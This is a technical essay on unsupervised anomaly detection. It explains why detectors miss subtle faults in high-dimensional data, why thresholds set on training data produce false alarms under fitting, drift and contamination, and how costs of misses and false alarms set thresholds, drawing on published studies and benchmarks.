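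A fault that shifts one attribute by 3 standard deviations has a Δ² of 9. With 100 attributes, the squared distance averages 100 for normal data and 109 for such faults. This difference of 9 is smaller than the standard deviation of the squared distance for normal data, which is 14. A false positive rate of 5% requires a threshold of 124, which most of these faults don't reach. The table gives the results for different numbers of attributes, calculated from the exact distributions.

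| Attributes | Recall at a 5% false positive rate | Normal data flagged if recall is to stay at 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 5% |
| 10 | 49% | 33% |
| 100 | 16% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 7.5% | 80% |

With 1,000 attributes, the detector is barely better than one that flags 5% of inputs at random. Reiss and colleagues prove that when the number of attributes d is large, the difference between recall and the false positive rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. Lowering the threshold can restore recall, but with 100 attributes the detector would then flag two-thirds of normal data.

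The theorem applies to a score that adds up the deviations of all attributes. Testing each attribute separately detects this fault more often. With 100 attributes and an overall false positive rate of 5%, separate tests have a recall of 35%, compared with 16% for the summed score. If a different fault shifts all 100 attributes by 0.3 standard deviations each, which moves the input equally far from the centre, separate tests have a recall of 8%, while the summed score still has 16%. Choosing between the two scores therefore requires some idea of whether faults affect one sensor or many.

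This problem is much smaller for large faults. A detector would still catch a shift of 10 standard deviations in one of 100 attributes 99.9% of the time. Real sensors are also correlated, so 1,000 channels may vary in far fewer than 1,000 independent ways. The theorem therefore matters mainly for subtle faults, such as early wear, in systems with many unrelated measurements.

Reiss and colleagues observed the same pattern in real data. They trained a nearest-neighbour detector on the medical records of healthy people and tested whether it could pick out people with diabetes. When they added the eight attributes in order of relevance, the results improved up to the fourth and got worse with each one after that.

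In another experiment, the anomalies were unusual facial expressions, and the features came from a large pretrained network. Scoring by distance to the nearest normal examples gave an AUROC of 0.60. A simple classifier trained on labelled anomalies reached 0.89 with the same features. The features contained the necessary information, but the distance gave equal weight to everything else in them.

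### Obvious anomalies that an autoencoder rebuilds well

Reiss and colleagues did not analyze autoencoders. Bouman and Heskes proved that a linear autoencoder can perfectly rebuild readings far outside the normal range. They suggest that something similar happens in deep networks with the common ReLU units, which output zero below a cutoff and rise in a straight line above it. Beyond the edge of the training data, no more units switch on or off, so the network behaves like a linear one and can keep rebuilding inputs along a straight line. An autoencoder can also rebuild mixtures of two groups of normal data it has learned.

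Bouman and Heskes trained an autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s. It compresses each image into two numbers, and they searched the possible pairs for images that it would rebuild almost perfectly. One of these images resembles no particular digit, but its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any normal image was 8.47. A network trained on 0s and 1s rebuilt a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for normal images.

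Detecting either of these images would require a threshold below the score of every normal image, which would raise the false positive rate on the training data to 100%.

Bouman and Heskes looked for such images on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often real faults score this low. The effect also depended on the choice of digits and on the random numbers used to start the training, and in some runs it vanished after one round of training and returned after the next. Low error on unfamiliar inputs is not always a flaw. One region with few training examples contained slanted 1s, which a useful detector should accept. The same ability to generalise prevents false alarms on new normal data and causes misses on anomalies, and without labels an operator cannot tell which a given network will do. Bouman and Heskes advise users to at least search their own networks for badly misjudged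 inputs.

The available repairs have drawbacks. A memory module limits what the network can rebuild, but Bouman and Heskes note that it severely weakens reconstruction in general, which would raise the scores of normal data too. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025), a particle physics paper, aims to make reconstruction error rise as the density of the training data falls. An autoencoder that achieved this would no longer rebuild distant anomalies, but its score, like any density model's, would depend on the choice of scale. According to *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026), researchers still do not fully understand when autoencoders fail and when they can be relied on.

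### Supplying the missing knowledge

Detectors find real faults because the people who build them supply knowledge about which differences matter. That knowledge can come from context, pretrained features, a choice of attributes, or labels.

Context, such as a command log, can distinguish events that produce identical readings. The log must be complete and its times must match those of the telemetry, since a calibration missing from the log will set off a false alarm. This method also assumes that a command's usual effects are harmless. If an operator sends the wrong command and the spacecraft obeys, a model conditioned on the log will give the result a low anomaly score.

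Pretrained features come from a network already trained on a large general collection, usually of images. Using them assumes that faults change something the network learned to represent. Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, argue that such detectors respond to the absence of familiar features but miss anomalies made of new ones. Adding a separate score for the parts of an image that the network could not explain reduced missed anomalies by up to 40%.

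Their comparison also shows how specialised the features can be. PatchCore, a detector that compares small patches of an image, had an AUROC of 0.99 on factory defects but only 0.67 when the anomalies were whole objects of the wrong kind. Another detector, FITYMI, had an AUROC of 0.99 on the whole-object anomalies and 0.86 on the defects.

Engineers can also choose the relevant attribute themselves, which helps if they choose correctly. Reiss and colleagues tested this on images of cars seen from different angles, where the anomaly was an unfamiliar model of car. Without guidance, a detector with pretrained features had an AUROC of 0.88. Training it to distinguish car models raised this to 0.97, but training it to distinguish viewing angles lowered it to 0.67.

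A few labelled anomalies can show directly which attributes matter, as they did for the facial expressions, but this assumes that future faults will resemble the labelled ones.

Labels for rare normal events may be easier to get, because every investigated false alarm provides one. The European benchmark recommends that a detector stop flagging such an event after its first occurrence, but none of the 20 algorithms its developers shortlisted could explicitly learn to do this. Mission2's 644 events belong to 32 classes, so a detector that memorised each class after one example would raise at most 32 false alarms about rare normal events instead of 613. However, commanded and uncommanded resets belong to the same class, so a detector that learned to ignore resets after the first commanded one would also miss it when the spacecraft reset itself because of a fault.

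## Why new normal data score higher than the training data

Rare normal events cause false alarms because they would look unusual in almost any record. Routine operation causes them too, because new normal data often score higher than the normal data engineers used to set the threshold. If engineers set the threshold so that 1% of the known normal readings exceed it, they expect a false positive rate of 1%. The real rate can be many times higher because of how models fit their training data, changes in normal operation, or worsening measurements.

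### Training scores are too low

A model fits the examples it learns from, including their noise, so it gives them lower scores than equally normal examples it has never seen. Suppose a simple forecasting model has p adjustable numbers, which training sets to minimise the squared error on n readings, and every reading contains unpredictable noise with a variance of 1. The model partly fits this noise, which reduces its average squared error on the training readings to 1 − p/n. New readings taken under the same conditions contain different noise, so what the model learned from the old noise raises its average squared error on them to 1 + p/n.

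The table applies this to 1,000 training readings, with a threshold that 1% of the training errors exceed. The calculation assumes that the errors follow a bell curve and that every reading influences the fit equally.

| Adjustable numbers | Threshold | False positive rate on new readings |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.51 | 1.4% |
| 250 | 2.23 | 4.6% |
| 500 | 1.82 | 14% |
| 900 | 0.81 | 55% |

Deep networks often have more adjustable numbers than training examples, so the formula doesn't apply to them, but they can memorise noise as well.

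PatchCore's scoring method gives new normal images higher scores than training images. It stores a selection of patches from the training images and scores a new image by how far its patches are from the nearest stored ones. A stored patch is at distance zero from itself, while a new photograph of a flawless product never matches the stored patches exactly. In *The Threshold Paradox*, Cools, Stassin and Mahmoudi (2026) found that PatchCore's training images scored systematically lower than new normal images, so a threshold based on the training scores flagged many flawless products.

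They measured the problem for Dinomaly, a more recent detector, using MVTec AD, a standard collection of photographs of 15 kinds of factory objects and materials. With a threshold chosen using the labelled test images, Dinomaly classified 98% of the images correctly. With a threshold at the 97.5th percentile of the training scores, its accuracy fell to 79% and its recall was 1.00.

Since recall was 1.00, practically all the errors were false alarms. The F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 0.87, so there were about 30 false alarms for every 100 defects. If those 30 were 21% of all images, there were about 42 normal images for every 100 defects, and the detector flagged roughly 70% of the normal images instead of the 2.5% that the threshold should have flagged.

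Cools and colleagues also tested their own extension of Dinomaly, which had an accuracy of 95% and a recall of 0.98 without using test labels. They attribute the improvement to a module they added to reconstruct the image. But they also set the threshold on 25% of the normal training images, which they held out of training, and it is unclear whether they did the same for the original Dinomaly. If they didn't, using held-out images may explain part of the improvement.

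Such a calibration set removes the error because the model was not trained on it. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains that the scoring rule is fixed once training ends, so it scores calibration data and new data the same way. If both come from the same distribution, their scores do too, and about 1% of new normal readings will exceed a threshold that 1% of the calibration readings exceed. For the model with 250 adjustable numbers, this would raise the threshold from 2.23 to 2.88. The higher threshold does not improve the model, and a fault that scores 2.5 would now be missed. Holding out calibration data also leaves the model less data to learn from.

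The calibration set must not contain near-copies of the training data. Engineers often cut vibration recordings into overlapping windows, each of which might share half its samples with the next. Splitting these windows randomly between the two sets would put overlapping windows in both, so it is safer to hold back whole recordings for calibration.

### When normal operation changes

A calibration set represents only the conditions in which it was recorded. Afterwards, machines wear, seasons change, operators introduce new operating modes, and someone replaces a lamp or moves a camera. Any resulting change in the normal data between training and use is a distribution shift.

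Suppose a bearing's temperature in winter averages 60 degrees with a standard deviation of 2, and the alarm sounds above 64.7 degrees, which 1% of winter readings exceed. If the average rises by 2 degrees in summer, 9% of normal readings will exceed the threshold. If it rises by 4 degrees, 37% will.

*Deep Visual Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination and Anomaly Heterogeneity* (Patra) describes a solar power plant where infrared cameras photograph the receiver that absorbs the concentrated sunlight. The images follow a strong daily pattern and vary with the weather, so a model has to learn what is normal under the current conditions. Normal data also depend on the system's own state. *PATH* (Correia, Goos and colleagues, 2024) simulates an electric car's powertrain, where the same driving test looks different when repeated because the first run has partly discharged the battery. The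 simulated cooling system plays no role when the battery is cold. A detector trained only on cold starts would probably give a high score to the first normal run in which the cooling pump switched on.

Healthy machines can also differ from each other. Sánchez Andreu (2026), in *Auditing Frozen-Encoder Anomaly Detection Across Mechanical Systems*, tested a detector on nine bearings that ran until they failed. When the reference data came from a fixed period early in each bearing's own life, the detector raised no false alarms in the healthy period that followed. When the reference data came from other recordings, the average false positive rate in early life was 69%, and eight of the nine bearings had false alarms. The dataset doesn't record when the damage began, so the early readings are only presumed to be normal.

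Fitting and distribution shift probably both contributed to the false alarms in another experiment from the same audit. In each of three runs, the detector learned from 120 early recordings, and about 0.1% of their windows exceeded its threshold. On 250 other healthy recordings, the false positive rate was 16.6% in one run, 0.5% in another and 0.05% in the third. Fitting alone should have had a similar effect in all three runs, since each had the same number of training recordings. The differences suggest that normal vibration changed much more in the first run than in the others. These results used features from a network that was apparently untrained because of a loading error. With features from a network trained on photographs, the rates ranged from 2.1% to 4.6%, at least 20 times the target.

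### Scores that move and scores that mix

A change in lighting can raise all scores together or make normal products harder to distinguish from defective ones. Suppose normal scores average 0 and fault scores average 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the results of two different shifts, with the old threshold and with one reset so that 1% of the new normal scores exceed it.

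| Situation | Threshold | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original conditions | 2.33 | 1% | 95% |
| All scores rise by 2 | 2.33 | 37% | almost 100% |
| All scores rise by 2, threshold reset | 4.33 | 1% | 95% |
| Only normal scores rise by 2 | 2.33 | 37% | 95% |
| Only normal scores rise by 2, threshold reset | 4.33 | 1% | 37% |

Recalibration fully corrects for the first shift. After the second, it lowers the false positive rate to 1%, but the detector misses nearly two-thirds of the faults. An operator who has only normal data cannot tell the two cases apart, because in both the false positive rate rises to 37% and returns to 1% when the threshold is reset. Thresholds that follow drift automatically have the same limitation.

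Efe and Temizel (October 2026) measured the two effects separately in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*. They tested detectors of logical anomalies, such as a missing or extra part, on photographs of five kinds of product. They randomly assigned each test image to one of seven conditions: unaltered, darkened by 20, 40 or 60%, or shrunk by 5, 10 or 15% as if the camera had moved back. None of these changes affects whether the product is correct.

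The four detectors that compare images with normal examples lost between 9.7 and 34.1 AUROC points on a 100-point scale. To find the cause, Efe and Temizel calculated the AUROC within each altered condition. Any drop there means the detector separates normal and defective products less well even when all images have the same lighting and distance. The rest of the loss appears only when images from different conditions are mixed, because their scores have shifted relative to each other.

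| Detector | AUROC, unaltered images | AUROC, mixed conditions | Loss within conditions | Loss from mixing conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 97.7 | 68.1 | 22.7 | 6.9 |
| SALAD | 96.4 | 62.3 | 10.8 | 23.3 |
| LogSAD | 89.2 | 73.9 | 11.7 | 3.6 |
| PatchCore | 75.4 | 65.7 | 7.1 | 2.6 |

Separate thresholds for each condition would therefore help SALAD most, although its AUROC within conditions would still average only 85.6. Separate thresholds would do little for CSAD. For that model, Efe and Temizel recommend keeping the lighting and camera as close as possible to those used in training.

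These drops in AUROC don't translate directly into false alarms, because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. But at the strongest settings, CSAD and SALAD scored most normal images higher than the median anomaly in the unaltered images, so a threshold that originally caught half of the anomalies would flag most normal images.

The test conditions were harsher than those in many factories. On average, the test altered six images in seven, and someone would presumably notice and fix lights that had lost 60% of their brightness. But the alterations were synthetic and left out the sensor noise and uneven illumination of real low light.

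Efe and Temizel also built a classifier that learns from normal images and images edited to show defects, rather than measuring distance to normal data. It lost only 0.7 points, from 93.2 to 92.5, even though its training included neither darkened nor shrunken images. Efe and Temizel don't know exactly why it is so robust. It is less accurate than CSAD and SALAD on unaltered images, and it requires a person to describe each product and check the edited images.

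Computer systems show similar failures. *Benchmarking Anomaly Detection Across Heterogeneous Cloud Telemetry Datasets* (2026) reports a group of recordings in which a detector found a real anomaly but also repeatedly flagged normal samples, because the data had shifted since training. The study attributes the poor result to calibration rather than to the detector. Recalibration may therefore help, but operators will keep receiving false alarms until it is done.

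### Features that merely accompany normality

Some shifts cause false alarms because the model has learned to rely on an irrelevant feature. Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts*, gave the example of a bank whose normal transactions mostly take place during business hours. A detector may learn to treat the time of day as a sign of normality. It then flags honest customers who are active at night and misses a fraud committed at noon. Training on normal data alone encourages this, because the data contain no examples of fraud during business hours.

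Carvalho and colleagues' causal model divides each input into a part that determines whether it is an anomaly and a part that depends only on the environment, such as the hospital where an image was taken. Ideally, the network's features would depend only on the first part. To encourage this, they added a training penalty that measures, for every pair of environments, the distance between the distributions of features that the network computes from normal data. The penalty is zero when these distributions are identical.

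Adding the penalty to six detectors raised AUROC by 2 to 8% on tissue images from hospitals that were not in the training data. In another test, water birds were normal and land birds were anomalies. The training data had 3,498 images of water birds against land and only 184 against water. When all the test images had water backgrounds, the penalty raised AUROC by 5 to 15%.

The remedy works less well if the environment and the fault affect the same measurement. Suppose a healthy bearing runs at 40 degrees in winter and 60 in summer, and an overheating one reaches 60 in winter. If temperature is the only measurement, features that are identical for healthy bearings in both seasons must be the same at 40 and 60 degrees, so they cannot reveal the overheating. If the model also receives the outdoor temperature, 0 degrees in winter and 20 in summer, it can use the difference, which is 40 for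 a healthy bearing in either season and 60 for the overheating one. Carvalho and colleagues conjecture that their penalty is sufficient when faults don't influence the features that vary with the environment, a condition the bearing's temperature violates.

The method also needs labels for the environments and a weight for the penalty. Too much weight removes useful information and, in the extreme, can give every input the same features. Carvalho and colleagues suggest a simple search for the best weight, but comparing AUROC at different weights requires labelled anomalies, which most operators lack.

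In *Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift*, Cao, Zhu and Pang (2023) trained a network, without environment labels, to give similar features to a normal image and to altered copies of it. They also adjusted the features of each test image towards those of a random training image. This raised AUROC by more than 10% on shifted data. Someone still has to decide which changes are harmless. For example, they left out shearing and moving the image because these could turn a normal product into a defective one.

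### Noise, gaps and uneven sampling

Scores can also rise when the machine behaves as before but the measurements get worse. Suppose a model's prediction errors have a standard deviation of 1, and it raises an alarm when an error exceeds 2.58 in either direction, which happens for 1% of normal readings. If a loose cable adds independent noise with the same standard deviation, the standard deviation of the errors rises to 1.41 and the false positive rate to 6.9%. The average reading doesn't change, so checking averages would not reveal the problem. An alarm may still be useful if it leads someone to the cable, but a crew looking for a worn bearing won't find one.

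Missing readings cause more false alarms when a detector examines long windows. Correia and colleagues used windows of 256 time steps. If 1 reading in 1,000 is missing at random, 23% of such windows contain at least one gap. Suppose the software fills gaps with zeros in a pressure signal that normally reads 50 with a standard deviation of 2, and the model reconstructs a value near 50. A single gap then pushes the window's average squared error over the threshold, and the false positive rate rises from 1% to about 23%. Repeating the last valid reading avoids this increase, but any fault that begins during the gap stays hidden until the data return.

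Irregular sampling especially affects forecasting detectors. If a temperature drifts randomly, the standard deviation of its change grows with the square root of the elapsed time. Suppose a model is designed for readings one minute apart and uses a threshold that 1% of one-minute changes exceed. After a gap of four minutes, changes are typically twice as large, and 20% exceed the threshold. If one reading in ten follows such a gap, the overall false positive rate is 2.9%. A model that takes the elapsed time as an input can allow for larger changes after longer gaps. Patra took this approach at the solar plant, where cameras record images at irregular intervals. One of the detectors developed there estimates how likely an image is, given the earlier images and their timestamps.

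Calibrating on data with realistic noise and gaps would also bring the false positive rate back to 1%, but it would do so by raising the threshold for every reading, including the clean ones.

### Hidden faults that raise the threshold

Unnoticed faults in the calibration data have the opposite effect. Suppose a calibration set of 1,000 runs includes 50 faulty ones, all of which score higher than every normal run. If the threshold is set so that 1% of the runs exceed it, the 10 runs above it will all be faulty, and the other 40 faulty runs will fall below it. The detector will therefore catch only about one in five future faults of the same kind. It will also raise almost no false alarms, so it will seem to its operators to work unusually well.

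A contamination rate of 5% is plausible because it is the median share of anomalies in a collection of 57 test datasets, according to *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*.

The damage can be far worse when the threshold is the highest score in the calibration data, because a single severe fault can then determine it. Correia and colleagues set thresholds this way for the simulated powertrain. Their faults included a weaker cooling pump, a larger wheel diameter and failed regenerative braking, which normally recharges the battery. They trained a detector called TeVAE once on normal runs only and once on data in which about 8% of the runs were faulty. For comparison, they searched for the threshold with the best F1 score, which requires labelled test data that an operator wouldn't have.

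| Training and calibration data | Threshold | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal runs only | highest score | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Normal runs only | best possible | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 8% faulty runs | highest score | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 8% faulty runs | best possible | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Contamination harmed both the model and the threshold. Even at the best possible threshold, the F1 score fell from 0.80 to 0.58, so the faults had become harder to separate from normal runs. But the threshold caused most of the drop in recall from 0.52 to 0.01, since a better one would have raised recall to 0.50.

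More unlabelled data can improve the model but make its threshold worse. In *DQS*, Correia, Goos and colleagues (2025) retrained the detector as unlabelled data accumulated over 28 simulated days. Its best possible F1 score rose from 0.20 to 0.68. But its F1 score at the threshold actually used fell from 0.16 to 0.04, because a larger calibration set was more likely to contain a fault with a very high score.

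Training also lowers the scores of any faults in the training data. In an experiment in *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework*, 10% of PatchCore's training images were defective, and the same images remained in the test set. On one collection of product photographs, the AUROC was 0.27, far worse than guessing, presumably because PatchCore had stored patches from the defects it was supposed to find. Testing on the same images is an extreme case, but a machine that already had a defect when engineers recorded its "healthy" data will keep showing that defect in later data.

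The same study combined each detector's score with a second score from CLIP, a network that compares images with written descriptions of normal and defective products. This raised PatchCore's AUROC on those photographs from 0.27 to 0.63, but lowered the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.78 for a detector that had performed better despite the contamination.

Other methods look for the faults in the training data. The cleaning method of Masakuna and colleagues finds suspicious examples by tracking how closely an autoencoder reproduces each one early in training. The method in *IMPACT* relabels suspected faults as anomalies and learns from them. On some datasets, its performance improved as contamination increased.

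Checking a few runs by hand can also help a great deal. In their 2025 experiment, Correia and colleagues chose one run on each of five days for an expert to label, picking runs whose scores followed different patterns over time. With a threshold based on these five labels, the F1 score after 28 days averaged 0.53 instead of 0.04, though it varied widely between repetitions. The labels did not help on the first day, when the model had been trained on too little data to separate faults from normal runs at any threshold.

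## How to weigh a missed failure against a false alarm

Correia and colleagues used five labelled runs to find a threshold with a much better F1 score, but that score doesn't measure the loss from each error. Missing a weak cooling pump may ruin a battery, while a false alarm may waste an hour of a mechanic's time. The best threshold depends on how these losses compare and how often each error occurs.

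### The cheapest decision

Suppose that a reading leaves a probability p that something is wrong. An alarm costs C_false if the machine is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. Silence costs C_miss if there is a fault, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. If correct decisions cost nothing, an alarm is cheaper than silence when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the detector should raise an alarm whenever the probability of a failure exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. An alarm that is 99.8% likely to be false can therefore be worth investigating.

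In practice, correct decisions also cost money, because a crew still has to repair the faults it catches. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a general version of the rule that depends only on differences between costs. C_miss is then the extra cost of missing a fault instead of catching it. If a destroyed pump costs 1,050 and an early repair costs 50, C_miss is 1,000.

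Elkan warns that it is easy to measure these costs from inconsistent starting points. In the cost table of a published dataset on bank loans, refusing a bad customer costs 0 and refusing a good one costs 1, although the bank has the same amount of cash either way. The table counts the profit lost by refusing a good customer as a cost, but doesn't measure the refusal of a bad customer from the same starting point.

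### High stakes and rare faults

The probability p depends on the base rate π as well as on the reading. Let L be the likelihood ratio, which says how many times likelier the reading is under a fault than in normal operation. Bayes' rule gives p/(1 − p) = L × π/(1 − π), so the cost rule becomes: raise an alarm when

L > (1 − π)/π × C_false/C_miss.

Suppose that a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm and that one reading in a million comes from a fault. The odds against a fault are then 999,999 to 1. Multiplying these odds by 1/1,000, to account for the greater harm of a miss, shows that a reading should raise an alarm only if it is at least about 1,000 times likelier under a fault than in normal operation. If the two errors were equally bad, it would have to be about a million times likelier, so the greater harm of a miss offsets only part of the effect of rarity.

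The table compares different thresholds if normal scores average 0 and fault scores average 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. The costs are for a million readings containing one fault on average, and the unit is the cost of one false alarm.

| Threshold | Recall | Cost of false alarms | Cost of misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 98% | 22,750 | 23 | 22,773 |
| 3.0 | 84% | 1,350 | 159 | 1,509 |
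| 3.7 | 62% | 108 | 382 | 490 |
| 4.0 | 50% | 32 | 500 | 532 |
| No detector | 0% | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The total cost is lowest at a threshold of about 3.7, where the detector misses more than a third of the faults and still raises about 175 false alarms for every real one. Lowering the threshold to 2.0 to avoid expensive misses would cost almost 23 times as much as having no detector. The high cost of a miss therefore doesn't justify a very low threshold by itself, although 2.0 would be the best choice if a miss cost a million times as much as a false alarm.

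Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, recommends dividing a detector's expected cost by the lowest expected cost of any fixed decision, which here is never to raise an alarm. The ratio is 0.49 at a threshold of 3.7 and 1.5 at 3.0. When the ratio is above 1, the operator would do better to change the threshold or switch the detector off.

The costs and the base rate must refer to the same unit. If a fault lasts for 1,000 readings and a crew investigates a whole run of alarms in one visit, the calculation should count events instead of readings.

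### What an unsupervised detector lacks

An unsupervised detector can't apply the rule directly, because its score is not the probability of a fault. For example, a fault is not necessarily twice as likely at a reconstruction error of 8 as at an error of 4.

Even a perfect density model supplies only half of the likelihood ratio, because it describes normal operation and not the faults.

An unsupervised detector also lacks the base rate of faults, and it doesn't produce a probability that could be corrected for it. A classifier trained on labelled data does, and Elkan proves a formula for the correction. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of faults and normal readings gives a new reading a 99% probability of being a fault, or odds of 99 to 1. If faults really make up one reading in a million, the odds fall to about 1 to 10,000, which is too low for an alarm even if a miss is 1,000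 times as bad as a false alarm. The correction assumes that only the base rate has changed, and that faults and normal readings each look the same as they did in training.

Costs can still rule out some thresholds. Even a detector that caught every fault would cost more than it saved if its false positive rate exceeded about π × C_miss/C_false, which is 1 in 1,000 in the example. An operator can check a threshold against this limit using held-out normal data, the cost ratio and a plausible range of base rates, without knowing what faults look like. The check can only rule out thresholds that are too low, since a detector whose false positive rate is below the limit may still catch nothing.

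### Fixing one error rate

The Neyman–Pearson approach does not require a cost ratio. The operator sets the highest acceptable false positive rate and looks for the detector with the highest recall within that limit. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best detector flags the readings with the highest likelihood ratios, as the cost rule does, but the false positive limit determines the cutoff.

Lowering the threshold never reduces recall, so the best threshold for a given score is the lowest one that stays within the false-alarm budget. Normal data are enough to estimate that threshold, but not to determine whether a different score would catch more faults within the same budget.

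A false-alarm budget also implies a cost ratio. In the example above, a false positive rate of 1% corresponds to a threshold of 2.33, where a reading is only 3.7 times as likely under a fault as under normal operation. With one fault in a million readings, this threshold minimizes expected cost only if a miss costs about 270,000 times as much as a false alarm. If a miss costs less than that, the usual 1% is too cautious for faults this rare, and a higher threshold would cost less overall.

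In *Unsupervised spiking feature learning for event-based pedestrian crossing detection*, Teklu, Sakhai and colleagues (2026) argue that recall within a fixed false-alarm budget is the relevant measure for a safety function. Their system learned its features without labels but used labels to train its final classifier. On simulated images, it detected 71.6% of crossing pedestrians at a false positive rate of 5% and 83.5% at 10%. About 19% of the images showed a crossing, so raising the rate from 5% to 10% added about 40 false alarms and 23 detections per 1,000 images, or fewer than two false alarms per extra detection. If only one image in 1,000 showed a crossing, the same recall and false positive rates would mean about 420 false alarms per extra detection, a much worse trade-off.

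The operator can instead set a minimum recall and then minimise false alarms. This suits dangerous faults better, but it requires examples of them. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 95%, a detector would have to catch all of 59 randomly chosen faults, or all of 299 for a recall of at least 99%. The European Space Agency's data from the spacecraft Mission2 contain 31 anomalies, so catching all of them would show only that recall is at least about 91% for faults like those.

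### Weights in published benchmarks

Some benchmarks state explicitly how much worse a miss is. In a 2015 contest that Clifford, Silva and colleagues (2015) describe in *The PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2015*, entrants wrote software to decide which heart-rhythm alarms from intensive-care monitors were false. The score was

(TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + 5 × FN),

where TP and TN are the true and false alarms that the software classified correctly, FP the false alarms it let through and FN the true alarms it suppressed. Clifford and colleagues wanted to punish the suppression of life-threatening events "especially harshly", but they don't derive the factor of five from an estimate of harm.

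The weight of a suppressed true alarm also changes with an entry's score. If the score is S, on a scale from 0 to 1, suppressing one more true alarm lowers it as much as letting through 1 + 4S more false ones. A suppressed true alarm therefore counts as much as five false alarms only near a perfect score. It counted as 4.3 for the winning real-time entry, which scored 0.81, and as 2.7 for one of the organisers' example programs, which scored 0.41. The hidden test set had 157 true alarms and 343 false ones. Software that let every alarm through would have scored 0.314, and software that silenced every alarm, missing all 157 emergencies, would have scored 0.304. With a fixed weight of five, the second program's total penalty would have been more than twice the first's.

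The truck maker Scania used a real cost model in a 2016 contest. According to the contest description, Lindgren's *IDA 2016 Challenge* (2016), an unnecessary check by a mechanic costs 10, and missing a truck with a faulty air-pressure system, which may then break down, costs 500. The total is the sum over all errors, so a miss always counts as much as 50 false alarms. The training data contain 1,000 trucks with the fault and 59,000 without it. At that ratio, checking a truck lowers the expected cost if its readings are more than 1.2 times as likely with the fault as without it. However, the 59,000 trucks were in the data because other components had failed, so the ratio doesn't give the base rate in a healthy fleet. If one truck in 1,000 had the fault, the threshold would be 20 at the same costs.

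The Numenta Anomaly Benchmark scores detectors on streams of data such as machine temperatures and server loads. *Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (Lavin and Ahmad, 2015) describes three scoring profiles, or sets of weights, and *Conformal k-NN Anomaly Detector for Univariate Data Streams* (2017) lists their values. In the standard profile, an early detection earns 1 point, a miss loses 1 and a false alarm loses up to 0.11. The second profile doubles the penalty for false alarms, and the third doubles the penalty for misses.

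*Anomaly Detection in Predictive Maintenance* (2021) gives a default penalty of 1 for both missed failures and false alarms, but Lavin and Ahmad's worked example reaches its total of 0.6909 only with a false-alarm penalty of 0.11.

A miss lowers the score by more than its penalty, because the detector also forgoes the reward for a detection. In the standard profile, a miss scores 2 points less than an early detection, the same as 18 false alarms. It scores only 1 point less, or 9 false alarms, than a detection at the end of the permitted window, which earns nothing. The table uses each benchmark's weights to calculate how probable a fault must be for an alarm to be worthwhile. It includes a second Scania dataset, Component X, whose costs depend on how close a truck is to failure.

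| Benchmark | False alarms equal to one miss | Raise an alarm above |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care alarms | at most 5 | at least 17% |
| Scania air pressure | 50 | 2.0% |
| Scania Component X | 29 to 50 | 3.4% to 2.0% |
| Numenta, standard | 9 to 18 | 10% to 5% |
| Numenta, fewer false alarms | 4.5 to 9 | 18% to 10% |
| Numenta, fewer misses | 18 to 27 | 5% to 3.5% |

Only the Scania weights come from a company's view of its own losses. Lavin and Ahmad chose the standard profile so that a detector raising alarms at random 10% of the time would score zero on average, and they call the other two profiles "somewhat arbitrary". They encourage users to set their own weights. They also note that a miss on an expensive factory machine costs far more than a false alarm, while a data centre with spare servers may tolerate an occasional miss, so one set of weights can't suit both.

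*Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Anomaly Detection in Real-World Cloud Telemetry* (Dhyani and Mukherjea, 2026) compares detectors on records from IBM's cloud service. The network TimesNet detected six incidents with 110 false alarms, and an improved autoencoder detected five with 66. TimesNet is the better choice only if catching one more incident is worth 44 more false alarms. It had the higher Numenta score in both profiles tested, which Dhyani and Mukherjea attribute mainly to early detection. On the counts alone, the autoencoder would score higher under the standard profile, because one more early detection gains 2 points and 44 distant false alarms lose almost 5.

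### Why F-scores are not cost models

Many studies use an F-score instead of explicit costs. The F-beta score combines precision and recall:

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall).

With β = 1, the Fβ score is the F1 score. A β above 1 gives recall more weight than precision, and a β below 1 does the opposite. The European Space Agency's benchmark lists "No false alarms" among its priorities and measures it with a version of F0.5 that counts events. *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (2026) also uses F0.5, because unnecessary investigations can take up a lot of engineers' time.

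Ferrer rewrites the score to show what it does with errors:

1 − F_β = (β² × misses + false alarms) / (β² × faults + alarms).

The numerator of 1 − Fβ is a weighted count of errors in which a miss counts β² times as much as a false alarm. For F0.5, β² is a quarter, so by the numerator alone four missed failures are as bad as one false alarm. But the denominator grows with the number of alarms, right or wrong, so of two detectors with the same weighted count of errors, the one that raises more alarms scores higher. Suppose there are 100 faults. One detector misses 40 and raises 20 false alarms, and another misses 10 and raises 50. Both make 60 errors, but their F1 scores are 0.67 and 0.75. *Indirectly Supervised English Sentence Break Prediction Using Paragraph Break Probability Estimates* (2021) shows that no value of β gives the same score to all sets of predictions with equal numbers of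 errors.

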